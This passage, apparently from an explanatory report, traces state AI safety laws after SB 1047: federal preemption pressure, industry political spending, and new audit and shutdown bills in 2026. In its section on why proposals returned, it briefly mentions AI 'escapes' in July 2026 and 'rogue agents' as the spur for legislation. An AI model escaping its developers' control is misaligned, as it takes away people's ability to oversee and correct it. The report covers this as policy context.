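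An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have blocked SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law because of this order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois and California passed their audit laws the following year. The order may still have discouraged other states. Lawyers have also suggested challenging New York's law as compelled speech, on the grounds that the government may not force companies to say certain things. That argument is stronger against a law that requires companies to publish frameworks than against a ban on dangerous releases, so choosing disclosure may have created a legal weakness that SB 1047's central duties did not have.

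Technology companies and investors also put money into elections. Meta set up a California political committee in August 2025 to support candidates who favored lighter AI rules. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year.

Leading the Future, a political network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group. A legislator considering a strict bill now had to expect an expensive campaign, though it is unclear how much the money changed any law.

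### Why the proposals returned

The most immediate cause was the escapes of July 2026. MLex reported that OpenAI called them a "warning shot" and that policymakers increasingly did not want companies "grading themselves" on safety. Bengio had made the same complaint, in almost the same words, two years earlier. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that by mid-September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Opponents of SB 1047 had dismissed the dangers it addressed as science fiction, but Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) described rogue agents as "science fiction come to life."

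OpenAI and Anthropic would have to undergo compulsory audits, so their change of position is good evidence against the claim that such audits would be unworkable. It is weaker evidence about the burden on smaller firms, which have less money for auditors. Large companies also had a reason to prefer one national standard to different rules in every state, and OpenAI told California it preferred federal requirements.

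Meta's point about missing standards was still valid in 2026, when researchers and regulators were looking for agreed tests. But they had not found them after two years without SB 1047. The bill would have required the state to issue binding audit rules by 2027, and California now expects to set its criteria for expert auditors a year later.

The new bills are much weaker evidence that SB 1047 would have prevented a catastrophe. The July incidents hurt nobody, and Illinois's auditors have not yet examined a company. Politics also changed for reasons largely unrelated to the 2024 arguments, including the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Even the White House had shifted its position, with its SI Force giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act's approvals would in effect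 formalize the administration's existing approach.

On December 7, California legislators introduced bills that would temporarily stop work on self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so if the bills pass, his successor will decide whether to sign them.
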